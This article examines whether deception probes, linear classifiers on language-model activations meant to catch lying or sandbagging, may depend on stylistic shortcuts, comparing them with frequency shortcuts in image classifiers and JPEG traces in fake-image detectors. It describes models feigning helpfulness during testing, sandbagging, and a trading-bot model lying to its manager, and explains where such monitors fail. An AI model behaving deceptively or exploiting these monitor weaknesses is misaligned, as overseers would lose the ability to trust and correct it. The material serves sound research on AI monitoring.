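# Do deception probes rely on superficial frequency artifacts? How to test a probe for shortcuts

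## What a deception probe is and why image research raises a doubt about it

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, to score whether the model is being dishonest. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, use the term for linear classifiers that separate activations during deceptive replies from those during honest ones. Because a probe works on activations, it can in principle catch a lie that looks ordinary on the page.

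Developers want such a tool because the usual way of supervising AI systems depends on text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning it wrote while planning them. This works less well if models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as the reason monitors that inspect activations directly are becoming more urgent at Anthropic.

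People worry most about strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines this as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. A model might feign helpfulness during testing and act differently once deployed, or it might sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability on a test). From the outside, either model could look much like an honest one.

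Probes are also cheap to run because they reuse activations that the language model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a second language model to check everything the first one handles can double the running cost. The paper's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks rather than deception, but deception probes offer the same saving.

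### From activations to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer is a block of computation that draws in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at one token and one layer. The models in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) have 28 to 64 layers, and an activation in a model of that size typically holds a few thousand numbers. A 200-token reply from a 40-layer model therefore produces 8,000 activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls activations opaque to a human reader.

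Each layer mixes in information from earlier words, so the same word has a different activation in a different context. For example, "the" produces a slightly different vector after an instruction to be honest than after an instruction to deceive. A probe uses these differences.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot means that one multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds up the products. Take a toy activation of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.2. The score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of activations, the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies, and b sets where zero falls.

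Logistic regression is the standard way to find w and b. It converts a score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is about 0.69 for the toy score of 0.8. The penalty is −log p if the example is labeled "deceptive" and −log(1 − p) if it is labeled "honest", so the toy example's penalty is 0.37 if its label is "deceptive" and 1.17 if its label is "honest". The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty over the training set, usually with an extra penalty for large weights. Deception enters this procedure only through the labels, so the procedure can settle on any direction that separates the two groups of examples.

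What a probe learns depends on where its two sets of examples come from. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used recipe that goes back to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researcher writes two system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede a conversation. One reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". Under each prompt, the researcher inserts the same factual sentence as the model's reply, for instance one that begins "The blue whale is the". The model processes the inserted words as if it had generated them itself.

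The researcher then collects the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five, and fits a logistic regression to predict which prompt came before the reply. Dropping the last five tokens cuts the sentence off before the model reaches "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot succeed by detecting whether the fact is true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) instead removes the last five words of each fact and trains on the five tokens just before the cut.

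The model never tells a lie in this training set. The label "deceptive" means only that the text, such as half a sentence about a whale, follows an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The method assumes that this instruction puts the model into a state that also arises when it actually deceives someone.

Cooney and colleagues also train a probe on the token where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question such as "did you lie in the last message?". In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations and labelled each by whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier in the conversation.

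Once its weights are fixed, the probe can score new text. It scores each token, and a pooling rule, most often the average, combines these scores into one for the whole reply.

### Ranking, thresholds and false alarms

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen deceptive reply than to a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half.

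Suppose a probe gives three deceptive replies scores of 2.4, 1.1 and 0.3, and three honest replies scores of 1.5, 0.3 and −0.8. Of the nine possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest reply, the deceptive reply scores higher in six and ties in one. Counting the tie as half gives 6.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5. If every score changed sign, the result would be 2.5 out of 9, or 0.28, so a value well below 0.5 means that the probe still separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order.

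AUROC measures how well a probe ranks replies, but a monitor in use has to decide which replies to flag. The developer therefore sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every reply that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of honest replies that are flagged. With the threshold at 1.0, the toy probe catches two of the three deceptive replies and flags one of the three honest ones. At 2.0, it flags no honest replies but catches only one deceptive reply. The AUROC is 0.72 in both cases. If some change in the input raised all six scores by 5, the AUROC would still be 0.72, but every honest reply would be flagged.

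Cooney and colleagues choose the threshold at which the probe flags 1% of the model's replies to Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. If those replies are honest, this sets the false positive rate at 1%, at least for similar conversations. Most flags can still be wrong if deception is rare. If a developer screens a million replies a day and 100 are deceptive, a probe that catches all 100 will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred will be right.

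Published AUROCs are often very high. For example, *Among Us* (2025) reports values of 95% to 99% for linear probes tested on kinds of data they had not trained on.

### Four things a high score might reflect

At least four different things tend to occur together in the data, and a probe could have learned to detect any of them, so a number like that doesn't by itself show that the probe detects deception.

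The first is a false statement. A classifier that sorts true statements from false ones is a truth probe rather than a deception probe, since models often say false things by mistake. Most researchers therefore narrow the target to statements that the model believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues define lying this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such statements knowing falsehoods, and note that one can turn out to be true if the model was wrong about the facts.

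A probe might instead detect an instruction to lie. Many experiments get their deceptive examples by asking the model for them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, uses a set-up from earlier work in which the model sees factual statements under a truthful, deceptive or neutral instruction. The deceptive instruction tells the model to respond incorrectly. A model that complies is doing what the user asked, so the user is not fooled.

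Safety researchers mostly care about intent to mislead, which is much harder to establish. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by reflex, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A language model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Role-play makes intent even harder to judge. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret service agent, assures the President that a facility is secure after a breach. It also describes its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would, which suggests that it treated the exchange as fiction.

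Those stage directions raise the remaining possibility that the probe reacts to the style of the text in which lying occurs. A probe trained on many such scenes might learn to recognise theatrical prose. Smith and colleagues describe a related problem that arises when researchers pick out deceptive examples by searching the model's written reasoning for plans to deceive. Every example found this way contains explicit talk of deceiving, so a probe that detects only such talk will appear excellent.

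The first three come apart in quite ordinary cases:

| Case | False statement? | Instruction to lie? | Intent to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong date that it takes to be right | Yes | No | No |
| The model, told to pretend to be deceptive, processes "The blue whale is the" | Not yet either way | Yes, in effect | Unclear |
| The model plays a lying agent in a scene it treats as fiction | Yes | Often implied | Doubtful |
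| The model picks true facts that leave a false impression | No | No | Yes |
| A model acting as a trading bot denies to its manager that it used inside information | Yes | No | Disputed |

The last row is a test that several deception-probe studies use. Smith and colleagues question even this test, because its scenario gives the model an elaborate persona, which the model may treat as a role to play. The table has no column for the look of the text because it can vary freely within every row, as when the same false denial is written briefly or at length, in plain or florid language.

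### The doubt

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when circumstances change. A surface cue is a property of the text, such as wording, style, format or length, that can vary without changing whether the model is deceptive. Many shortcuts are surface cues, but some are not. For example, an instruction to lie is more a part of the situation than a matter of style, but a probe that depends on it will fail on a model that deceives unprompted. Some surface cues are also harmless. If honest and deceptive training replies are equally long, the probe cannot use length to tell them apart.

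In image research, some detectors built to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs scored almost perfectly while relying on traces of file compression, because the real and generated pictures in their data had been saved differently. The test pictures had the same difference, so testing could not reveal the problem. A deception probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might also be relying on a superficial difference in its data, and we can't tell from the score alone. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which audits monitors of this kind for AI agents, warns that on a related task, a nearly perfect score need not mean that a monitor identifies malicious content.

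Linear probes may be prone to learning shortcuts. Activations encode much besides honesty, including the text's topic, tone and supposed speaker, because the model needs this information to predict the next word. A probe also has thousands of weights and often little training data. Natarajan and colleagues use about 200 facts per training set. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to d + 1 points in general position into any two groups, even random ones. Each fact supplies several tokens, so there are more than 200 points, but the probe still has a lot of room to fit a direction that has little to do with deception. Testing on fresh examples can catch a probe that has merely memorised the training set, but not one that relies on a shortcut also present in the fresh examples.

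How much it matters that a probe relies on a shortcut depends on what the probe is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it detects something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, a developer uses the detector to support a claim like "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability". A probe that detects style might be of some use for auditing, as long as the style correlates with lying, but it would be worthless for supporting a claim like that. A developer who did not know what the probe had learned could not tell whether it was fit for the stronger use.

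## What "frequency" can mean for a probe that reads text

In image research, "frequency" usually means spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour changes from one pixel to the next. A clear sky has mostly low spatial frequencies, while fur and film grain have high ones. Some image classifiers use patterns of this kind as shortcuts, as the next section describes. A language model that reads text receives tokens instead of pixels, so "frequency" has to mean something else before it can apply to a deception probe. The table compares spatial frequency with three other senses:

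| Sense | What changes | Along what | Can a linear deception probe exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial frequency | Brightness or colour | The pixels of an image | No, because text has no pixels |
| Function frequency | A classifier's output | The range of possible inputs | No, because a linear score changes at a constant rate |
| Token-axis frequency | An activation or a score | The tokens of a text | Only through pooling, and averaging keeps just the constant part |
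| Change across layers | The activation at one token | The layers of the model | Not if the probe reads a single layer |

People easily confuse spatial frequency with function frequency because both come up in research on image classifiers. Suppose a classifier scores a row of four pixels as p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄. An even row such as 5, 5, 5, 5 scores 0, and a striped row such as 9, 1, 9, 1 scores 16, so the score responds to the finest stripes possible in the row. But the score is a smooth function of the pixels, because brightening the first pixel by one raises the score by one whatever the other pixels are. A classifier can therefore depend entirely on fine texture and still have a very low function frequency.

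Frequency can also mean how often a word occurs. If "definitely" appears more often in the deceptive training replies, a probe can use that difference. This is a surface cue that a text-only classifier could use too.

A token's activations at 40 successive layers can be treated as a signal with frequencies, and one detector, covered in the section on time scales, does this. An ordinary probe reads a single layer, so it has no information about how fast that signal changes. For such a probe, change across layers matters mainly through the choice of layer, which can have a large effect. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained logistic-regression probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open language model. On a test where the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, AUROC rose from 0.76 at the shallower layer to 0.84 at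 the deeper one. On multiple-choice questions that the model answers wrongly under pressure from a harmful context, AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.31, so the deeper probe tended to rank honest answers above deceptive ones.

### Spectral bias

The well-known finding that neural networks favour low frequencies is about function frequency. Fourier analysis breaks a function into sine waves, where the slow waves give its broad shape and the fast waves its fine detail. Neural networks tend to fit the slow waves first during training, which *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) named spectral bias. Another group described the same tendency at about the same time and called it the "frequency principle".

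Rahaman and colleagues built a target function by adding ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce the target from 200 evenly spaced points. During training they repeatedly took the Fourier transform of the network's output to see how much of each wave it had reproduced. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and the fast waves accounted for most of the error. In a second experiment they shifted the trained network's weights in random directions, and the fast waves in its output deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones.

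With real images the direct method is impractical, because a Fourier transform over hundreds of pixel values would need far too many samples. The researchers instead took two classes of handwritten digits and added to each label a sine wave that depends on the overall size of the image vector. The network readily learned a low-frequency wave and did worse on the true labels. With a high-frequency wave, its error on the true labels first fell and then rose, because the network learned the real distinction between the digits before it learned the wave.

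The usual explanation splits the network's error into components that shrink at different speeds. *Spectral methods* (2026) gives the formula for idealised cases:

εₖ(t) = εₖ(0) · e^(−ηλₖt)

Here εₖ is the k-th component of the error, t is training time, η is the learning rate, and λₖ is an eigenvalue, a number that depends on the network and the data. If ηλ is 1 for one component and 0.01 for another, less than 1% of the first remains at t = 5, compared with 95% of the second. Spectral bias appears when slow waves have the large eigenvalues.

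Neural networks don't always learn low frequencies before high ones. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) changed the activation function, which is the simple nonlinear function inside each unit of the network (not an activation in the sense used here). The standard choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a simplified one-layer model with ReLU, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as the fourth power of the number of units. With a suitably scaled triangular bump called the Hat function, the ratio stays bounded. When Hong and colleagues trained networks to fit sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, the ReLU networks showed the bias and the Hat networks did not.

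*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured function frequency in modern image classifiers. One of its methods extends the label-noise idea to many classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifiers learned slow waves almost immediately but had still not learned some very fast waves after 250 passes through the data.

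Their other method, which needs no retraining, gradually blends one photograph into another, typically in 50 to 100 steps, and records the classifier's output at each step. A Fourier transform of that sequence shows how much of the variation is rapid. As training went on, the outputs became smoother between photographs of the same class and less smooth between photographs of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate classifiers. This makes sense, since a good classifier's output should change sharply between a cat and a dog but hardly at all between two cats.

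More recent work has found cases where networks don't learn low frequencies first. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, analyses one-layer networks on the surface of a sphere and finds that high frequencies converge faster under some starting conditions, so Zhai calls the principle a tendency rather than a rule. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, find that very wide and deep networks, given inputs that are not too large, learn fastest along the dataset's principal modes, the patterns along which its examples vary most. They construct features from random sine waves centred on a chosen frequency. The network shows the usual preference for low frequencies when the chosen frequency is zero, but otherwise it learns frequencies near the chosen one before low ones.

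Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, study weighted sums of fixed functions in which only the weights are trained. In these models, too, lower frequencies need not converge faster. The speed of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps between the fixed functions. A linear probe has this form, and its fixed functions are the coordinates of the activation. If the activations are centred on zero, the overlap matrix is their covariance matrix, and its eigenvalues are the variances of the activations along different directions.

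### Why spectral bias does not carry over to a linear probe

The blending test scores a probe on the blends (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁ of two activations h₀ and h₁, where t goes from 0 to 1. If a linear probe gives the two activations scores of s₀ and s₁, it gives the blend a score of (1 − t)s₀ + t·s₁, which is a straight line in t. This holds whether the probe has learned honesty, politeness or noise. Converting the score into a probability bends the line into an S-shaped curve, but the curve still only rises or only falls. Training can change the line's slope but can't make it oscillate, so spectral bias can't make a linear probe favor low function frequencies over high ones.

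A quadratic probe is slightly more flexible, because its score can change direction once along such a line. Moustafa and colleagues tested one that adds products of pairs of coordinates to the linear score. Its average AUROC over four kinds of deception and two depths was 0.42, against 0.47 for plain logistic regression, though it did better in a few individual cases. Both averages are below chance, so they are weak evidence of what a quadratic probe could do with better training data, but they suggest that adding the quadratic terms did not fix whatever went wrong there.

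The language model underneath the probe is highly nonlinear. Changing one word in a prompt may change the activations a lot, so the probe's score can differ sharply between similar texts. But this sensitivity comes from the language model's own training, and fitting a probe doesn't change it.

### The nearest linear counterpart

A linear probe does have a bias of its own, toward directions in which activations vary a lot. Ridge regression shows this most clearly. It gives each training example a label y, say +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest, and finds the weights that minimise

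(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ)² + λ|w|²

The first term is the average squared error over n examples. The second penalizes large weights, and λ (here a setting, not an eigenvalue) controls the strength of the penalty. Most deception probes use logistic regression, usually with the same kind of penalty. Ridge regression behaves similarly and has an exact solution.

Choose directions along which the activations vary without correlation to one another. Along one of them, let s be the variance of the activations, c their covariance with the label, and v the probe's weight. The part of the total that depends on v is

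s·v² − 2c·v + λ·v²

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = c/(s + λ). Without the penalty, v would be c/s, so ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the unpenalised fit.

Suppose one direction encodes writing style with a variance of 100, another encodes honesty with a variance of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the label. They are then equally predictive, and without a penalty a typical movement along either would shift the score by 0.6. With λ = 10, the fractions are 100/110 = 0.91 and 1/11 = 0.09, so a typical movement shifts the score by about 0.55 in style but only about 0.05 in honesty. If a reply is honest but has a deceptive style, its score will lean toward deceptive. This happens because a direction with little variance needs a large weight to affect the score much, and the penalty discourages large weights.

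The imbalance is worse when the two features coincide completely. Suppose every deceptive example is at +10 on the style axis and +1 on the honesty axis, and every honest example is at −10 and −1. The variances are still 100 and 1, but the ridge solution with λ = 10 gives style a contribution of 100/111 to the score and honesty 1/111, a ratio of 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Making the penalty tiny barely changes the contributions, which approach 100/101 and 1/101. With λ = 10, a reply with a deceptive style and honest content would score 99/111, or 0.89, which is close to the label for "deceptive".

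Training by gradient descent has a similar effect even without a penalty. In Hong and colleagues' formula, each step multiplies the error along a direction by one minus the ratio of that direction's eigenvalue to the largest eigenvalue. With variances of 100 and 1, the first step fits the style direction completely. The honesty direction is 10% fitted after ten steps and needs 69 steps to reach half. If training stops early, the probe will have mostly learned style. The arithmetic is the same as in spectral bias, except that high variance takes the place of low frequency.

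A common precaution is to standardise the activations by rescaling each coordinate to a variance of 1. This would solve the problem if style and honesty occupied separate coordinates, but models usually spread a feature over many. Suppose style has a variance of 100 and raises two coordinates together, while honesty has a variance of 1 and raises one coordinate as it lowers the other. Each coordinate contains half of each feature's variance, so its variance is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. Standardising divides both features' variances by 50.5, which leaves 1.98 for style and 0.02 for honesty, still a ratio of a hundred to one.

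Whitening instead rescales the data along its directions of greatest and least variance, which would make the two equal. But it would also magnify every direction that contains only noise, and there are many of those with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred training facts. It also couldn't help if style and honesty coincided perfectly in the training data, because the data would then contain nothing to distinguish them.

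There is good evidence that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, even when they have learned both equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to output two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy one was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in its last internal layer.

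The researchers then trained new classifiers on those internal activations, with labels that the two properties predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both properties equally when both were weak predictors, but relied much more on the easy one when both were strong. This fits the calculation above, where the imbalance grew once the two features coincided. However, the easier property does not always dominate. In one type of image network in the same paper, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn.

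### What a probe learns when two features coincide

A set of experiments on "feature strength" tests the same idea on a language model's activations. The experimenter trains a classifier on texts in which two features coincide. For example, one class is Spanish code and the other is English prose, so either language or the difference between code and prose would separate them perfectly. The experimenter then tests the classifier on Spanish prose and English code. If it puts Spanish prose with Spanish code, it has learned to sort texts by language.

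The experiments cover 37 features, which form 663 usable pairs. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and another model checked that each had the intended features. The main probe is linear and reads activations from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over all tokens in a passage.

Each feature's strength can be expressed as a single number, like a chess rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts which feature the probe will follow. The prediction was right for 96.5% of the pairs left out when fitting the ratings. A feature's strength for the probe is approximately determined by how far it moves the average activation, as in the ridge example, where a separation of ±10 overwhelms one of ±1.

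Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and harmful advice were among the weakest features, while the strongest included the choice of language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying stayed near the bottom at every layer. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence an outrageous lie, moved the probe by only 0.22 on average, on a log-odds scale where clear wins were often by 5 to 20. It changed the winner in only one of the 663 pairs. Adding an instruction that named the intended feature before the passage also barely moved the probe.

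This is worrying for deception probes, but it is not a direct test of them. "Lying" here means a passage contains a clearly false claim. Another model wrote the passage and Qwen3-1.7B only read it, so the feature is closer to what a truth probe targets than to an intent to mislead. A model that small may also fail to recognise some of the falsehoods. The pairing is also deliberately extreme. In the training recipe from the previous section, by contrast, the same half-sentence about a blue whale follows both the honest and the deceptive instruction, so language and spelling can't predict the label.

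The experimenter also left much of the work to AI tools, gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong. Other evidence supports the main result, though. The ranking for probes was nearly identical in four other language models, and the simple calculation above predicts it. So if a strong stylistic difference coincides with deception in the training data, a probe will probably learn the style.

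### Mean pooling keeps only the zero-frequency part

Token-axis frequency is the sense in which frequency applies most naturally to text. As a model reads, some entries in its activations change with every word, and others stay much the same for a whole paragraph. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, measure this with the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a sequence as a sum of cosine waves. For N values x₀ to x_{N−1}, the amount of wave number k is

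f(k) = Σ xₙ · cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k]

where n runs from 0 to N − 1. A larger k means a faster wave. For k = 0 the cosine is always 1, so f(0) is the sum of the values, or N times their mean. *Efficient Sentence Embedding using Discrete Cosine Transform* (2019) uses a slightly different scaling, under which the zeroth term is again proportional to the average. The mean over tokens is therefore the zero-frequency part of the sequence, and every other wave drops out when one takes the mean.

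This applies directly to the usual deception probe. Averaging its token scores gives the same number as scoring the average activation, because

(1/N) Σ (w · hₙ + b) = w · (average of the hₙ) + b

Either way, anything that rises and falls within the reply cancels out. Three replies of eight tokens each show what this can hide:

| Pattern | Token scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
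| Alternating | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One spike | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

In all three replies f(0) is 4, so mean pooling gives them the same score. The steady reply has no other waves. The alternating reply's largest other component is the fastest wave, k = 7, and the spike contains some of every wave. Maximum pooling, which takes the highest token score, gives each reply a different score.

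A style that runs through the whole reply should produce the steady pattern, and a single false number in an otherwise accurate reply should produce the spike. In a 200-token reply, a spike of 4 raises the mean by only 0.02, and a small difference in overall tone could easily outweigh that. Mean pooling therefore adds to the bias toward pervasive features. Pooling probably explains part of why lying was weak in the feature-strength experiments, but not all of it, since lying stayed weak when every sentence was false.

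Maximum pooling has a different weakness, which is that longer replies are more likely to raise false alarms. If each token of an honest reply independently has a 1% chance of scoring above the alarm threshold, a 20-token reply has an 18% chance of raising a false alarm, and a 200-token reply has an 87% chance. If deceptive replies in the test data happen to be longer, the probe will look better at detecting deception than it is.

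Neither mean nor max pooling uses the order of the tokens. The scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 have the same mean and maximum as the alternating reply, though they change far more slowly. A linear probe with either kind of pooling therefore cannot detect a rhythm in its scores. It can favour a frequency along the token axis only by keeping the constant part and discarding the rest.

A language model may capture some frequencies along the token axis better than others before any probe is applied. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) studies models that forecast sequences of measurements. A version of the Chronos-Bolt model that takes in 16 measurements at a time largely missed fast oscillations, while a version that takes in one at a time did much better. The result may not hold for text, but it shows that how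 designers divide a sequence can affect which changes a model picks up.

A slowly varying activation doesn't always come from slowly varying text, because each layer draws in information from earlier tokens. If a model writes a false date early in a reply and represents it as false, the activations at later tokens may all contain some trace of that. The brief event in the text then becomes a nearly constant signal that averaging doesn't remove. A model might likewise turn a rapid pattern, such as alternating short and long sentences, into a steady representation of the author's style. In the models that most deception probes read, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a lie in the last few words can't affect the activations before it and appears only as a brief signal at the end.

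## How frequency shortcuts were found in image classifiers and fake-image detectors

A Fourier transform splits a photograph into waves of light and dark with different spacings (spatial frequencies) and angles. A researcher can delete some waves, rebuild the picture from the rest and see whether a classifier still recognises it. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) used this method in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* to look for frequency shortcuts, small sets of spatial frequencies that alone are enough to make a classifier choose a particular class.

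### What an image classifier learns first

The researchers began with artificial images, because there they could decide which frequencies each class contained. They divided the range of spatial frequencies into four equal bands, from coarse to fine, and built four datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images. Each dataset singles out one of the bands and has four classes:

| Class | What its images contain |
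|---|---|
| 0 | The three other bands, plus a fixed pattern that no other class has |
| 1 | The three other bands |
| 2 | All four bands |
| 3 | Only the singled-out band |

ResNet18, a standard image network, did best on class 3 within the first few training steps on all four datasets, whether that class's band was the coarsest or the finest. Class 0, with its fixed pattern, came next. If networks always learned coarse patterns before fine ones, class 3 would have come late when its band was the finest. The order depended on how distinctive a class's frequencies were, not on whether they were low or high. This doesn't contradict spectral bias, which concerns the frequency of the function a network learns rather than the spatial frequencies in an image.

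Much of what was in the images also had little effect on the networks' predictions. Class 2 contains all four bands, yet for some pairs of bands, deleting both from the test images changed the network's accuracy on class 2 by only about one percentage point.

Real photographs showed a similar pattern. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and its hummingbird pictures are unusually weak at almost all frequencies. ResNet18 learned to recognize these two classes sooner than most of the other classes.

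### Ranking frequencies by removal

To find out which frequencies a trained classifier needs for a given class, Wang and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Delete one frequency from the images of that class.
2. Measure how much the classifier's loss, its penalty for wrong or unsure answers, goes up.
3. Repeat this for every frequency and rank them by the increase.
4. Keep only the top 5% of frequencies in every test picture, including pictures of other classes.
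5. Count how many pictures the classifier now assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly.

If pictures of the class still get the right label, the top 5% are sufficient. If many pictures of other things now get that label too, those frequencies push the classifier towards it whatever the picture shows. The researchers looked for classes where both happened. These are some of the results for ResNet18:

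| Class | Recognised in full pictures | Recognised from top 5% | Other pictures given this label, full | Other pictures given this label, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 1.3% | 19% |
| Trailer truck | 96% | 6% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

When images kept only 5% of their frequencies, the network still recognised most zebras but hardly any trucks. It also labelled an unfiltered photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, with high confidence. That photograph is useful evidence because the filtered images are unlike anything in the training data. The classifier still has to pick one of ten labels for them, so some of the wrong answers in the last column may just be the label it usually gives to unfamiliar images.

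Removing one frequency at a time can also miss shortcuts. If either of two frequencies is enough to identify a class, deleting one changes nothing, so both end up low in the ranking. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested many random combinations of frequencies, starting with large patches of the spectrum and narrowing down to small ones. On ImageNet-10, they found a set of about 5% of frequencies that let ResNet18 recognise 88% of airliners, and another that let it recognise 90% of oxen. With the sets from the one-at-a-time ranking, it had recognised 8% and 2%. A search for shortcuts in a deception probe could fail in the same way if it removed one cue at a time.

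The newer method was also fast enough to run on all thousand classes of the full ImageNet. One of the strongest shortcuts was for "window screen". ResNet18 recognised 66% of the full pictures in this class and 94% of the filtered ones, so the content that the filter removed had been lowering its accuracy.

Classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on new photographs and on photographs with added noise or blur, which largely keep the objects' texture. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and toys, which lose that texture, so a developer who tested only on photographs would have seen the shortcuts as a strength.

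### Larger models, augmentation and a misleading test set

In 2023, Wang and colleagues also tested two common remedies, the first of which was a larger model. ResNet50 depended less on the zebra shortcut than ResNet18 did, recognising only 16% of zebras from the top 5% of frequencies. But it recognised 70% of container ships that way, compared with 54% for ResNet18, and 54% of airliners, compared with 8%. ViT-B, which has a quite different design, recognised 92% of container ships from frequencies the researchers had worked out for a version of ResNet18. This suggests that the shortcut comes from the photographs more than from any one network.

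The other remedy is augmentation, which means altering the training pictures at random so that a network can't depend on incidental details. AutoAugment weakened both the zebra and the container ship shortcuts. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships, 88% of which the network then recognised from the top 5% of frequencies alone. A third method replaces the textures of objects to make networks rely on shape. The network trained this way recognised 98% of Siamese cats from the top 5%, but it also labelled 55% of the other pictures as Siamese cats. Each method changed which regularities were easiest to learn, and therefore which ones the network learned.

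The researchers then built a test set called ImageNet-SCT, with 70 pictures in each of ten classes that correspond to the original ten. Horses replace zebras because they have the same shape without the stripes, and fishing vessels replace container ships because their texture is similar. A fishing vessel counts as correctly classified if the model labels it "container ship". ResNet18 got 37% right on average, with 3% for horses and 43% for fishing vessels. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut can create an illusion of generalisation when the new test set also contains it.

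The numbers are fairly weak support for this. Fishing vessels scored six points above the average, or about four pictures out of 70, and fire trucks reached 61% although the researchers had found no shortcut for them. A classifier that doesn't label a horse as a zebra also hasn't obviously made a mistake. But a second dataset is a real test only if it breaks the link between the suspected shortcut and the label. That reasoning doesn't depend on these numbers, and it applies to deception probes too.

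### Detectors that recognised JPEG files

Detectors of AI-generated images are especially prone to shortcuts because they often have to rely on detail that people can't see. If a generated face looks real, the only sign that it's fake may be a faint statistical trace. Saving a file also leaves faint traces, so a detector may learn those instead.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset that pairs ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, most of them saved at a quality setting of 96 out of 100. JPEG compresses a picture by dividing it into small blocks and rounding the strengths of the waves that make up each block, most heavily at high frequencies. The generated pictures are PNG files, which are lossless. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by looking for traces of JPEG compression,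 without learning anything about how a generator works.

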